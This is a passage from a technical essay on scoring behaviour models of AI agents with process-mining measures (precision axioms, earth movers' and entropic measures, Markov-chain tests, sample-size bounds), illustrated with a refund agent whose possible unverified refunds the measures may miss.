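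Requiring longer matches partly solves the problem. With k = 2, vsre and svre share only r, e at the end, and vsre and vse share v, s. Swapping endings at either place gives the parents back, so more generations never add a run to the three recorded traces. This excludes s, r, e, but the consistency result no longer holds. Even if the refund agent were a directly-follows automaton and the log contained all eight of its steps, the automaton's estimated precision would stay at 0.73. Polyvyanyy and colleagues prove consistency for k = 1 but use k = 2 in the experiments they report.

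In those experiments, the true systems were 60 directly-follows graphs from the process mining company Celonis. The researchers generated 100 runs from each graph, extracted a model from the runs and estimated the model's scores as if the system were unknown. In all 12 results listed in the paper, bootstrapped precision was closer to the true value than ordinary precision, but often not by much. For one model of a loan process, the true precision was 0.60, ordinary precision was 0.48 and bootstrapped precision was 0.55. For a more varied hospital process, the figures were 0.66, 0.28 and 0.36.

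Recall was 1.00 whether the researchers measured it against the true system, the log or the bootstrap. None of the models missed any of the system's behavior, so the experiments could not show whether the bootstrap detects a model that new runs won't fit. The researchers acknowledge that their systems do not cover the full range of possibilities. So far, the evidence better supports using the method to correct precision, which otherwise drops whenever a model allows a valid run that nobody has recorded.

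### How many runs are enough?

Both the bootstrap and the directly-follows automaton need a log that contains every possible pair of neighboring activities. Cho and colleagues calculate how many runs that takes. Suppose the system has r different steps, meaning pairs of neighboring activities, and each occurs in a randomly chosen run with probability at least p. The probability that a particular step is missing from N independent runs is at most

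(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ e^(−Np).

The probability that at least one of the r steps is missing cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most r × e^(−Np). To keep this below a chosen risk δ, one needs

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ).

For SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues use r = 51, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. This gives 100 × ln(1,020), or 693 runs, well below the 1,600 in their training set. Their r may be slightly low, since their automaton of the failed runs alone has 60 steps, but using r = 60 would raise the result only to about 710, because r is inside the logarithm.

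Real runs are not fully independent, and the researchers found that this raises the required number of runs by about 11% on average. Their algorithm also drops most steps that occur only once in the log, so a rare step usually has to occur twice to be kept. If the step never occurs more than once per run, the required number rises from 693 to about 920 by the same reasoning.

The choice of p matters far more. A log cannot show that no step is rarer than one run in a hundred, so p is an assumption. If an overseer cares about steps that occur in one run in ten thousand, the bound rises to about 69,000 runs.

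The bound is also limited to the steps of the directly-follows automaton and doesn't cover the runs that those steps can form. Suppose the refund agent's true rates match its log. There are eight steps, and the rarest, s→e, occurs in 20% of runs, so 26 runs are enough to be 95% sure of seeing every step at least once. An automaton with all eight steps still allows the run s, r, e, even if the refund tool would never permit it.

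For a particular danger, such as an unverified refund, it is more useful to calculate directly how common it could be. None of the ten recorded runs contains an unverified refund. If the true rate is q, the probability of ten runs without one is (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls to 5% at q = 0.26. So at 95% confidence, unverified refunds could occur in up to 26% of conversations. Only eight of the ten runs involved a refund, so as a share of refunds, the limit is 31%. A thousand clean runs would lower the limit per conversation to 0.3%.

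This calculation assumes that future customers resemble past ones. Fraudsters will look for requests that make the agent skip verification, so they may get unverified refunds much more often than the customers in the log did. Tests in which people try to trick the agent can show that such a run is possible, but not how often it will happen.

### When the agent changes

All these estimates assume that the next run comes from the same system as the log. For an agent, this can suddenly stop being true, because the operator may switch to another language model, edit the prompt or add a tool, and a provider may update a model without changing its name. The old runs then come from a different system. Syring and colleagues give such drift as one reason they use "probability" only informally in their definition of generalization.

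Cho and colleagues have some evidence on whether an automaton still holds when the agent's language model changes. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same τ²-bench tasks with the same tools. An automaton built from all four models' runs replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000, and the researchers conclude that the structure does not depend on the model. However, a high score was almost inevitable because the automaton was built from the same runs it was tested on.

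A better test is to build the automaton from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. Average fitness was 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so most of the structure carried over, but up to about one step in 26 was new. Predictors of failure carried over less well. Their average AUROC fell from 0.877 on the model they were trained on to 0.786 on the others, and the worst pair of models, at 0.54, was barely better than guessing. All four models had the same tools and instructions, so the results do not cover a new tool or a rewritten prompt.

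A random split of the log would hide a change like this because both halves would contain old and new runs. It is safer to record the version of the language model, prompt and tools with each run, build the behavior model from earlier runs and test it on later ones. A sudden drop in fitness then suggests that the agent has changed, although the directly-follows automaton would still miss a new language model's unverified refunds.

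After a change to the agent, how far old runs still count as evidence depends on what produced the behavior. If the refund tool itself rejects unverified calls, the sequence s, r, e stays impossible with any language model, as long as nobody changes the tool. If the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt, a thousand clean runs with the old model place no firm limit on how often the new model will produce that sequence. After ten clean runs with the new model, the upper limit on that rate is 26% again.

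## What a sound measure must satisfy

An agent's fitness or precision score can change after an update because the agent changed or because the measure is flawed. Token replay scored the same run differently on two equivalent drawings of the concurrent net. In 2017, Tax and colleagues found no earlier work that had checked whether precision measures work as intended. They listed five requirements, which they called axioms, and looked for counterexamples.

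### Five axioms for precision

In the formulas below, T(L) is the set of distinct traces in a log L, and R(M) is the set of runs that a model M allows. Σ* is the set of all sequences of the known activities, and a flower model allows all of them.

1. The same log and model always give the same score, so prec(L, M) is a function. Escaping-edges precision breaks this rule when a run such as s, r, e has two equally good alignments and the software picks one of them.
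2. A model that allows more unrecorded runs never scores higher: if T(L) ⊆ R(M₁) ⊆ R(M₂), then prec(L, M₁) ≥ prec(L, M₂). The trace model, the directly-follows automaton and the flower model are nested in this way, and their escaping-edges scores of 1.00, 0.71 and 0.36 are in the right order.
3. The flower model scores strictly lower than any stricter model that fits the log: if T(L) ⊆ R(M₁) ⊂ Σ* and R(M₂) = Σ*, then prec(L, M₁) > prec(L, M₂). A model that forbids only a second refund must therefore beat it. (Tax and colleagues state the condition that the log fits in their text but leave it out of the formula.)
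4. Only the allowed runs matter: if R(M₁) = R(M₂), then prec(L, M₁) = prec(L, M₂). The concurrent net and a plain list of its four runs must get the same score.
5. Recording more runs that the model allows never lowers its score: if T(L₁) ⊆ T(L₂) ⊆ R(M), then prec(L₂, M) ≥ prec(L₁, M). If the refund agent produces the run s, v, e, the concurrent net no longer allows anything unrecorded, and its escaping-edges precision rises from 0.95 to 1.00.

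None of the measures that Tax and colleagues examined met all five axioms. Escaping-edges precision with one alignment per trace did especially badly. The researchers drew a flower model of three activities in two ways and scored both against a log with the single trace abc. One drawing scored 0.33, and the other, which has extra silent transitions, scored 0.52. A stricter model, in which every run starts with activity a, scored only 0.44. These scores show that the measure violates the second and fourth axioms. It also violates the third, which the researchers list as undecided.

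The refund agent's flower model shows how the measure can break the fifth axiom. Suppose in an eleventh run the agent follows vsre and then sends ten more replies. The flower model allows this run, yet the model's precision falls from 0.36 to 0.34, because each extra reply adds a point with four allowed steps and only one recorded step.

Precision based on negative events varied slightly from run to run. Over 20 repetitions, a model averaged 0.474, while a stricter version that added a rule linking an early choice to a late step averaged 0.464. Projected precision also scored a stricter model lower. It gave 0.6 to a model that allows any number of a's before b, but 0.5 to one that allows at most two. The score drops because limiting the loop splits one state of the automaton into several, some of which the log never reaches.

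### Twenty-one propositions

Van der Aalst's *Relating Process Models and Event Logs* (2018) widened the list to 21 propositions. Two apply to all measures, five to fitness, six to precision and eight to generalization. The paper marks twelve as broadly supported and nine as debatable. Syring and colleagues then tested existing measures against the propositions.

The table shows their verdicts on precision measures for the five propositions with broad support. It includes two early measures by Rozinat and van der Aalst. Simple behavioral appropriateness uses the average number of steps a model allows during replay, and advanced behavioral appropriateness compares which activities sometimes, but not always, follow or precede each other.

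| Precision measure | Always gives one defined score | Depends only on allowed runs | Never rises when the model allows more unrecorded runs | Never falls when the log gains fitting runs | Equals 1 if the model allows exactly the recorded traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of allowed runs that are recorded | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Simple behavioral appropriateness | no | no | no | no | no |
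| Advanced behavioral appropriateness | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Escaping edges, one alignment | no | no | no | no | no |
| Escaping edges, all alignments | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Negative events | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Projected precision | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Anti-alignments (2016 version) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Growth rates | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The simple ratio fails only because it is undefined for models with loops. Escaping-edges precision can fail even the last proposition. If a net has two separate transitions for the same activity, one of them can count as an escaping edge although the net allows nothing new. (The verdict that advanced appropriateness depends on more than the allowed runs is doubtful. Syring and colleagues credit Tax and colleagues with a counterexample, but the 2017 version of that paper reports the opposite.)

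Fitness measures did better. Alignment fitness met every proposition except a debatable one, that adding runs the model does not allow should never raise fitness. A log containing only the run s, r, e has an alignment fitness of 0.83 on the concurrent net. Adding the run v, s, s, r, e, which the net doesn't allow either, raises the average to 0.85. The increase naturally results from giving partial credit, so it seems a poor reason to reject alignments.

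Token replay broke more important rules, because its score depends on how the net is drawn and on the path chosen through silent transitions. The causal footprint, a table of which activities follow which, gave a fitness of only 0.72 to a log whose runs all fit the model. It counts differences in both directions, so fitness drops when the model allows behavior the log doesn't contain, which precision should measure instead.

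The propositions leave out simplicity. *Exploring Complexity* (2024) has since applied the same approach to measures of how complex a model is.

### Why generalization measures disagree

Syring and colleagues cite an experimental comparison by Janssenswillen and colleagues in which fitness measures behaved alike, as did precision measures. Generalization measures differed greatly, probably because each needs its own assumption about unobserved runs.

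The three generalization measures that Syring and colleagues tested make different assumptions. The measure that counts visits assumes that a state with many visits and few different next steps will rarely lead to a step not yet seen. The measure based on negative events counts how many steps the model allows among those that the log only weakly rules out. The measure based on anti-alignments assumes that new runs will take new paths between states that earlier runs already reached.

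All three measures violate two widely supported propositions. The first is that generalization never falls when a model allows more runs, and the second is that it never falls when the log gains another run that fits the model. For example, the refund agent's trace model lists vsre, svre and vse. On a log of only the seven runs that begin with v, the visit-counting measure gives this model 0.92. Adding one svre run to the log lowers the score to 0.81, which violates the second proposition.

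If generalization is the probability that the next run will fit the model, a run that fits should not lower it. But the measure estimates the chance of seeing something new, and new behavior in the log is good evidence that more will come, even if that behavior fits the model. Both quantities are worth knowing, but they are different, so it makes little sense to average or compare them.

### A net that allows anything after one wrong step

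A measure can meet all five axioms and still be useless. One that scores the flower model 0 and every other model 1 meets them all, because it is deterministic, depends only on which runs the model allows, never scores a looser model higher and never falls when the log grows. The share of random runs rejected, which Cho and colleagues used as their precision, comes close to this measure in practice.

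The second axiom is weak because its ≥ sign lets a stricter model score the same as a looser one. Tax and colleagues would have preferred to require a strictly higher score but thought this might be too strong a requirement. In the refund example, the axiom lets the concurrent net score the same as an extended version in which anything may follow the unrecorded run s, v, e. The extended net allows the agent to search, verify, reply and then pay out refunds forever.

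Its escaping-edges precision is still 0.95. Three runs reached the prefix s, v, and all of them continued with r. Both nets also allow e at that point, which counts as one escaping edge of weight 3. No recorded run takes that edge, so the calculation leaves out whatever the nets allow after it. Precision is therefore 55/58 for both nets.

| Model | Escaping edges | Anti-alignment, ε = 0.05 | Growth rates |
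|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent net | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Extended net | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Directly-follows automaton | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Flower model | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Which model looks better depends on the measure. The extended net scores far better than the automaton on escaping edges but far worse on growth rates, where it is close to the flower model. This failure does not violate the second axiom, because the two nets have equal scores.

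Polyvyanyy and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment. Their log had at most two a's before b, and they loosened the model step by step to allow more. Several measures, including escaping edges, gave the same score whether the model allowed three a's or twenty.

The most important comparison in the refund example is between the concurrent net and the automaton. The axioms do not determine which should be more precise, because each allows a run that the other excludes. Tax and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also set no requirements for logs that do not fit the model, because the field has not agreed on them.

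### What the entropy-based measures repaired

Precision based on growth rates closes the loophole shown by the extended net. Polyvyanyy and colleagues prove this for any ratio of the same form, as long as its measure of size is 0 for the empty set and strictly increases whenever a set gains a run. If a model that fits the log gains an unrecorded run, the denominator grows and the numerator stays the same, so precision must fall. If the log gains a new trace that the model allows, the numerator grows and precision must rise. The difficult part was finding such a measure for infinite sets. The growth factor of runs joined by a marker meets both conditions.

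The researchers then compared growth-rate precision with older measures. In one test, they scored two models that allow the same runs, a list of all 120 orders of five activities and a net that allows the five in any order. Only three measures gave both models the same score. In another test, they kept the model fixed and added more and more of a real log that the model fitted perfectly. Again, only three measures gave scores that never fell as the log grew. Growth-rate precision passed both tests, and every older precision measure failed at least once across the researchers' experiments.

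The calculation of precision and fitness together took less than ten minutes on a desktop computer for 13 of 15 real logs. The slowest log, whose automaton had 105,387 states, took two hours and 41 minutes. A log of long agent runs could produce an automaton as large. SWE-agent's 1,730 distinct runs average 87 steps, or around 150,000 in total before the software merges any shared parts.

Concurrency can make the calculation much harder, because it has to cover every state the model can reach. If an agent starts 20 independent searches at once, a small Petri net can describe them, but it has over a million states because each search may or may not have finished. *Entropia*, by Polyvyanyy and colleagues, offers variants of the calculation that tolerate skipped steps, but these enlarge the state space further.

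The scores can also be hard to use. For 10 of the 15 real logs, precision was 0.004 or 0.005. The models had growth factors of around 300 to 400, compared with less than 2 for the logs. Such scores correctly show that the models are very loose, but they make it hard to tell one loose model from another. Perhaps for these reasons, older measures remain common. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026), for example, still pairs token replay with escaping-edges precision.

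### Should frequencies count?

The fifth axiom compares sets of distinct traces, so if two fitting logs contain the same traces in different numbers, it applies in both directions and their scores must be equal. Escaping-edges precision breaks the axiom because its weights depend on how often each trace occurs. If the refund log had one vsre, eight svre and one vse, the automaton's score would fall from 0.71 to 0.65, although the distinct traces and the automaton would be the same.

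Van der Aalst's corresponding proposition is weaker, though Syring and colleagues call it identical. It covers only adding runs to a log, so precision could still rise as the same trace recurs. Under a separate, debatable proposition, copying the whole log k times should not change precision. Together, the two propositions prevent trace frequencies from affecting precision for fitting logs. If two such logs have the same traces, enough copies of either one contain every run of the other, so neither can score higher.

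Counting frequencies makes sense because a step that the agent has passed up a thousand times is more likely to be impossible than one it has passed up three times. But the frequencies in an agent's log often reflect someone's choice of test tasks. In that case, adding more tasks of one kind would change the precision score even if the agent and the model stayed the same.

Fitness raises the same issue. Average alignment fitness barely changes when one run in 1,000 is s, r, e. If the other 999 follow the three recorded refund traces, the concurrent net scores 0.93 on the fitness measure based on growth rates, which ignores frequencies. That score is low enough to prompt a closer look, but it would be the same with 500 unverified refunds, and an overseer needs to be able to tell the two cases apart.

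It therefore seems wrong to require every good measure to satisfy the fifth axiom. Weighted and unweighted scores are useful for different purposes, as long as the evaluation states which it uses. Two other debatable propositions also depend on purpose. One would give precision 1 to a model that allows only vse, because that run is in the log, even though the model leaves out every refund. This is acceptable only alongside a fitness score. The other would keep precision unchanged when the log gains a run that does not fit, which rules out replacing that run with its nearest match.

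### What an evaluation should report

*Concurrency-Aware Process Model Forecasting with Causal Nets* (2026) is a useful example of careful reporting. Its version of escaping-edges precision uses only prefixes that fit the model, so the paper gives the share of the log that these prefixes cover. It also reports how many calculations finished within the time limit. An evaluation of an agent's behavior model should state:

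- the exact measure, the software and any settings, such as ε or the number of allowed skips
- how it treats runs that do not fit, and what share of the log the score covers
- whether the score counts how often each trace occurred
- whether repeating the calculation or redrawing the same model changes the result
- how many calculations failed or ran out of time
- the scores of the flower model and the trace model on the same log, since a precision of 0.3 can be close to the minimum on one log and well above it on another
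- for escaping-edges precision, what the model allows after each escaping edge, or a second score from a measure that takes this into account

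## Frequencies: does the model predict how often things happen?

An evaluation can report all of these points and still miss how often each run occurs. Leemans, Maggi and Montali (2023) point out in *Enjoy the Silence* that a process in which 30% of quality checks fail is very different from one in which 2% fail, even if both have the same steps in the same order. An overseer of the refund agent might want to know how many conversations will end in a payment next month, which a model that only allows or forbids runs can't predict.

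Stochastic conformance is the agreement between the probabilities a model gives to traces and their frequencies in the log. The directly-follows automaton becomes a Markov chain once its transitions have probabilities, which can be estimated by counting in the log. The refund agent began with v in seven runs and with s in three, so these first steps have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. After v it went on to s seven times and to r three times, which again gives 0.7 and 0.3. The steps from s to r, v and e have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The refund step r always leads to e, which ends the run. The probability of a run is the product of its steps' probabilities, so vsre has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.245.

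| Run | Share of the log | Probability in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| vsre | 0.50 | 0.245 |
| svre | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| vse | 0.20 | 0.098 |
| vre (refund without a search) | 0 | 0.210 |
| sre (refund without verification) | 0 | 0.150 |
| se (search and reply only) | 0 | 0.060 |
| All other runs | 0 | 0.210 |

The chain predicts an unverified refund in 15% of conversations, although the log contains none. Yet each step has exactly the same frequency as in the log, and the chain's runs average one verification, one search and 0.8 refunds, as the recorded runs do. But some of the chain's runs have no verification and others have two or more. An overseer who compared only the average number of tool calls would miss this error.

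### Moving probability from run to run

The unit earth movers' measure treats the log and the model as two piles of earth and asks how much earth one has to move to turn one pile into the other. For a log L and a model M, it is

1 − Σ max(L(σ) − M(σ), 0),

where the sum runs over the distinct recorded traces σ, L(σ) is the trace's share of the log and M(σ) is its probability in the model. The refund chain falls short by 0.255 for vsre, 0.273 for svre and 0.102 for vse. These shortfalls add up to 0.63, so the score is 0.37.

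The concurrent net needs probabilities before it can be scored. In a stochastic Petri net, each transition has a weight, and its chance of firing next is its weight divided by the total weight of all transitions that could fire. Weights of 7 and 3 for v and s, and of 8 and 2 for the refund and the silent step that skips it, match the log's totals. With these weights, the net gives vsre a probability of 0.56, svre 0.24, vse 0.14, and sve, which is not in the log, 0.06. It scores 0.88, while a flower model with the log's activity frequencies scores 0.003.

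Silent transitions can make these probabilities hard to compute. If a net has a loop of silent steps, infinitely many paths can produce the same trace. In an example from Leemans and colleagues, the probabilities of such paths are 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on, which add up to 2/3. Earlier software approximated such sums. Leemans and colleagues instead combine the net with the trace and solve a system of linear equations, which gives the exact value for any net with finitely many states.

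A bigger problem for agents is that the unit measure treats similar runs as entirely different. The agent from the discussion of precision makes 20 free choices among four look-ups, so the correct model gives each of about a trillion possible runs the same probability, about one in a trillion. In a log of 1,000 different runs, each has a share of 0.001. The correct model therefore scores about 0.000000001, while a list of the recorded runs scores 1. This makes the unit measure close to useless for coding agents, whose runs seldom repeat.

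The full earth movers' measure also takes into account the distance between runs, so moving probability between similar runs lowers the score less than moving it between very different ones. The distance can be the one used in the anti-alignment measure, which is the number of insertions and deletions divided by the combined length of the two runs. With this distance, the refund chain's score rises from 0.37 to 0.89, and the concurrent net's from 0.88 to 0.98.

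This leniency can hide a model's errors. The runs sre and svre differ by one insertion, so matching the chain's 15% of unverified refunds to verified ones lowers the score by only 0.15 × 1/7, or about 0.02. A shop that saw the score of 0.89 would have little reason to suspect that the chain predicts an unverified refund in about one of every seven conversations.

The full measure is also slow. In tests on 16 public logs, Leemans and colleagues usually computed the unit measure in a few seconds at most, while the full measure took up to a day, even though it used at most 50,000 sampled runs per model. On a hospital log, the software ran out of memory when computing the unit measure for a net with 345 silent transitions.

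Some models in these tests scored over 0.8 on the full measure but 0 on the unit measure. This happened because two of the methods for estimating weights had given the silent transition that ends a run a weight close to 1, while the competing steps had weights in the tens of thousands. The models therefore hardly ever stopped where the recorded runs did, and every recorded trace had a probability near zero. Computing both measures can reveal this kind of mistake.

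### Counting bits

*An Entropic Relevance Measure for Stochastic Conformance Checking in Process Mining* (Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos, 2020) takes a different approach, based on data compression. An ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record an event of probability p, so a model that assigns high probability to what actually happens gives a short code. Entropic relevance is the average number of bits per recorded run, and lower is better.

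Under the refund chain, vsre takes 2.03 bits, svre 5.21 and vse 3.35, for an average of 3.25 bits when weighted by their frequencies. No model can average less than 1.49 bits on this log, because the agent's behavior varies. The trace model reaches this minimum if its probabilities equal the log's frequencies.

| Model | Unit earth movers' | Full earth movers' | Entropic relevance (bits per run) |
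|---|---|---|---|
| Trace model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| Concurrent net | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.60 |
| Directly-follows automaton | 0.37 | 0.89 | 3.25 |

If the model does not allow a run at all, −log₂ p is infinite. Polyvyanyy and colleagues replace it with the cost of spelling the run out step by step in a code that treats all activities as equally likely. A run of n steps over k activities then costs

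(n + 1) × log₂(k + 1)

bits, where the extra 1s allow for a marker at the end. They also add the cost of stating, for each run, which of the two codes applies. If s, r, e occurs as an eleventh run, spelling it out costs the concurrent net 9.29 bits, and the net's relevance worsens from 1.60 to 2.74. The automaton expected such runs, so its relevance improves slightly, from 3.25 to 3.20.

The flower model needs 11.12 bits per run on the original log. Spelling out every run without a model would take 11.15 bits per run, so an overseer learns almost nothing from the flower model.

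Entropic relevance penalizes a model for both missing and extra behavior. Extra runs take probability away from the recorded runs, which then need more bits to encode. To measure the two faults separately, an analyst can use the stochastic precision and recall in *Entropia*. Polyvyanyy and colleagues turn the log and the model into automata with probabilities, then compare the entropy of each with the entropy of the behavior they share. Computing these measures can take a long time on real logs, whereas entropic relevance took 0.47 seconds on average for a log of 43,809 runs.

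The number of bits also depends on how varied the process is. Good models of a log of traffic fines needed about 2.5 bits per run, while good models of a log of sepsis patients needed about 30, because the patients' cases vary more. Scores are therefore comparable only between models of the same log.

Relevance doesn't account for the size of the model, so a plain list of the recorded runs gets the best score. Polyvyanyy and colleagues recommend reporting size alongside relevance. Another remedy is to compute relevance on new runs, because any run missing from the list then has to be encoded in full.

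Machine learning researchers usually evaluate next-step predictions with cross-entropy, the average number of bits per step, and Cho and colleagues also apply it to their automata. Encoding the log's 38 steps with the refund chain takes 32.5 bits, or 0.85 bits per step. When every run fits, cross-entropy equals entropic relevance divided by the average run length. Dividing by run length can make an important error look small. Suppose an agent's runs have 87 steps and always include a safety check, but the model gives the check a probability of only one half. That error adds one bit per run, which raises the cross-entropy by only 0.01 bits per step.

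*DIFF-ERO* (De Smedt, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of neural networks that predict the next step of a process. A network trained on cross-entropy alone can predict next steps very accurately and still permit whole runs the process would never produce. The paper therefore adds a training signal derived from entropic relevance, which compares the network's table of step probabilities with one counted from the log. But both tables contain only pairs of neighboring activities. The refund chain would match such a table perfectly, so this signal could not correct its unverified refunds.

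Like the precision measures, these scores don't measure the harm a run could do. The concurrent net would score the same if its spare 6% of probability went to sre instead of sve.

### A likelier explanation for a faulty run

Probabilities can also help explain a single run. The ordinary alignment matches s, r, v, e, the run with the late verification, to sve, with the refund as a stray step. This takes only one change, but sve has a probability of 0.06 in the concurrent net. Matching the run to vsre, which has a probability of 0.56, takes two changes because the verification has to move to the front.

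A stochastic alignment weighs the two considerations against each other. For a path with probability p that is d changes away from the recorded run, Li and colleagues minimize

(log₁₀(d + 1))^α × (1 − log₁₀ p)^(1−α),

where the analyst chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the number of changes counts, and at α = 0 only the probability. With α = 0.5, the path vsre scores 0.77 and sve scores 0.82, so the alignment now reports a verification that came too late. That is a much better description of what went wrong. It also settles the tie for s, r, e, which is one change away from both vsre and svre, in favor of the more common vsre.

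Li and colleagues tried this on a university's travel expenses. The path closest to one employee's trip was three changes away and had a probability of 0.32%. It showed that two approvals by the administration were missing. With α = 0.5, the best path was one change further away but had a probability of 7.23%. It showed the same missing approvals and also suggested that the employee should have submitted the expense claim after the trip, not during it.

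But the explanation depends on α. For s, r, v, e, the stray refund is again the preferred explanation when α exceeds about 0.55, and the log can't be used to determine which value is right. Preferring common paths is also risky when an agent has a rare but legitimate procedure, because the alignment may compare a faulty execution of it with the everyday procedure instead. It makes sense to look at both kinds of alignment and investigate where they differ.

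### Does the next step depend only on the last one?

The refund chain is inaccurate because it is based on the Markov assumption that the probabilities of the next activity depend only on the latest one. This assumption fails at s, where the agent's next step depends on whether it has already verified the customer.

A second-order chain, whose probabilities depend on the last two activities, distinguishes the two cases. On the refund log, it gives vsre, svre and vse probabilities of exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But it has many more probabilities to estimate, and most pairs of activities may never occur in the log.

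TraceToChain, the pipeline from *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, includes tests of whether a first-order chain is good enough. After clustering the steps into states, it adds two final states, success and failure. It then estimates the probability of going from state i to state j as

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (cᵢ + m + 2),

where cᵢⱼ counts how often this step occurred, cᵢ counts all steps out of i, and m is the number of states without the two final ones. The added 1 is called Laplace smoothing, and it keeps steps that nobody has seen from getting a probability of zero.

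Smoothing changes the estimated probabilities a lot when the log is small. With one state per activity and every recorded run counted as a success, the probability of the step from s to r falls from 0.5 to 6/16, or 0.375. A second refund straight after the first, which never happened in the log, gets a probability of 1/14, or about 0.07.

The first test compares first-order and second-order chains by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for each free parameter. The pipeline computes

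ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that a chain gives to the data and k is its number of free parameters. It keeps the first-order chain if the result is positive.

For the ten refund runs, the second-order chain fits better by 12.2, which contributes −24.4. If every possible step counts as a parameter, the second-order chain has 64 more parameters, which contributes +128. The test then accepts the first-order chain, even though that chain allows unverified refunds, and would keep accepting it until the log had 53 runs in the same proportions. If only the steps that occur in the log count, the result is −28.4 and the test rejects the first-order chain. An evaluation that uses this test should therefore state how it counts parameters.

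The second test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares how many steps successful runs take in the log and in the chain. It measures the largest gap between the shares of runs that finish within any given number of steps. The pipeline rejects the chain if a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Without smoothing, the refund chain finishes 52% of its runs within three steps, compared with 20% in the log. This gap of 0.32 is too small to reject the chain, because with only ten runs the gap must be about 0.41. So a chain that predicts an unverified refund in 15% of runs can pass both tests.

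With more data, the AIC test works well, at least on artificial runs. The researchers generated 30 sets of 300 runs from a first-order chain, and the combined tests accepted the chain every time. They also generated 15 sets from a process with a longer memory. The AIC test rejected the first-order chain for all 15 of these sets, but the test of finishing times accepted it for all of them. Finishing times are evidently a poor way to detect memory, since two agents can take equally long but do things in a different order.

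The pipeline also reports the uncertainty of each probability in two ways. The first treats the added 1s as prior knowledge and computes a 95% interval from the counts. For the refund agent's step from s to r, this interval is 0.16 to 0.62, so we can conclude little more from ten runs than that the step is neither rare nor certain. The second is a bootstrap that resamples whole recorded runs.

In the researchers' own examples, the typical widths of the two kinds of interval differ by only about 0.01 to 0.03, but the intervals can differ greatly for events that have not happened yet. For the chance that one refund immediately follows another, the first method gives a range of 0 to 25%, and the bootstrap gives about 6% to 9%. The bootstrap only resamples recorded runs, none of which contains two refunds, so its narrow range mostly reflects the smoothing. The wider interval better represents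 the uncertainty about rare dangers.

To test the whole pipeline, the researchers used seven sets of artificial runs, each named after an agent framework such as ReAct or AutoGPT. They generated 400 runs per set from a known Markov chain with states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, and added noise. The pipeline learned a chain from half the runs and predicted the share of the other half that would succeed within any given number of steps. Its largest error was 0.053, and all seven chains passed the test of finishing times.

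These results show that the pipeline can recover a Markov chain when one exists. The researchers acknowledge that this is not evidence that real agents behave like Markov chains. They have not yet tested the pipeline on raw runs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, or τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, because those runs first need stable definitions of each step's features.

A single chain also doesn't account for differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 72% of runs. If all runs come from the same chain, five attempts all succeed with probability 0.72⁵, or 19%. But if the agent always succeeds on 72% of tasks and always fails on the rest, five attempts at the same task all succeed for 72% of tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes using the gap between these two figures as a warning sign. Unlike the tests on the chain itself, this check needs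 only the outcomes of repeated attempts, which many benchmarks already record.

### What a learning guarantee covers

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from an agent's runs and uses it to estimate, while the agent is working, the probability that the agent will stay safe. Each state in the chain is a combination of answers to yes-or-no questions. For a household robot, the questions might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long.

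This type of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct". For a chosen error ε and risk δ, and with enough runs, the learned chain's safety probability has at least a 1 − δ chance of being within ε of the true one. If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the predicted safety probability is 0.8, the range for the true value is 0.7 to 0.9. Ranges produced this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time.

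If a run passes through the same state many times, a slight error in one step can shift the final probability a great deal. The proof uses a conditioning number B to bound this effect. The error in the final probability is at most B times the largest error in any step, so keeping it below ε requires each step to be accurate to within ε/B. Making each step ten times as accurate takes about a hundred times as much data, so the number of runs needed grows with the square of B.

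For the household tasks, B ranged from 1 to 481, and the guarantee required between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For self-driving cars, which stay in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, B was between ten million and a hundred million, so the guarantee is unattainable in practice. For the cars, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues dropped the smoothing and settled for a weaker guarantee that covers only the safety property they check. This required 185 to 1,016 runs.

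The lower figure can be checked with a standard bound, which requires ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs to estimate a single probability to within ε, or 185 runs for these values. The researchers used only 30 runs for each scenario or task. By the same formula, 30 runs give a margin of about 0.25, so if the predicted safety is 0.7, the true value could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. The researchers acknowledge that 30 runs are too few for the guarantee and say they wanted to see whether the warnings were useful anyway, so any trust in the warnings has to rest on how well they worked.

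More runs would not close the other gap. The proof assumes that the agent really is a Markov chain over the chosen states, and the researchers concede that the guarantee does not cover a poor choice of states. If the refund log had a million runs in the same proportions as the original ten, every step probability would be accurate to about three decimals, but the chain would still predict unverified refunds in 15% of conversations. This is because the chain uses the latest activity as its state, which does not record whether the agent has verified the customer.

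Wang, Poskitt and colleagues avoid this mistake by deriving their questions from the safety rule. For the rule that no refund may come before verification, the questions are whether the agent has verified the customer and whether it has paid a refund. In the refund log, the agent took 13 steps from the state where both answers are no. Ten were verifications and three were searches, which leave both answers unchanged. None was a refund, so without smoothing the chain gives a refund before verification a probability of zero.

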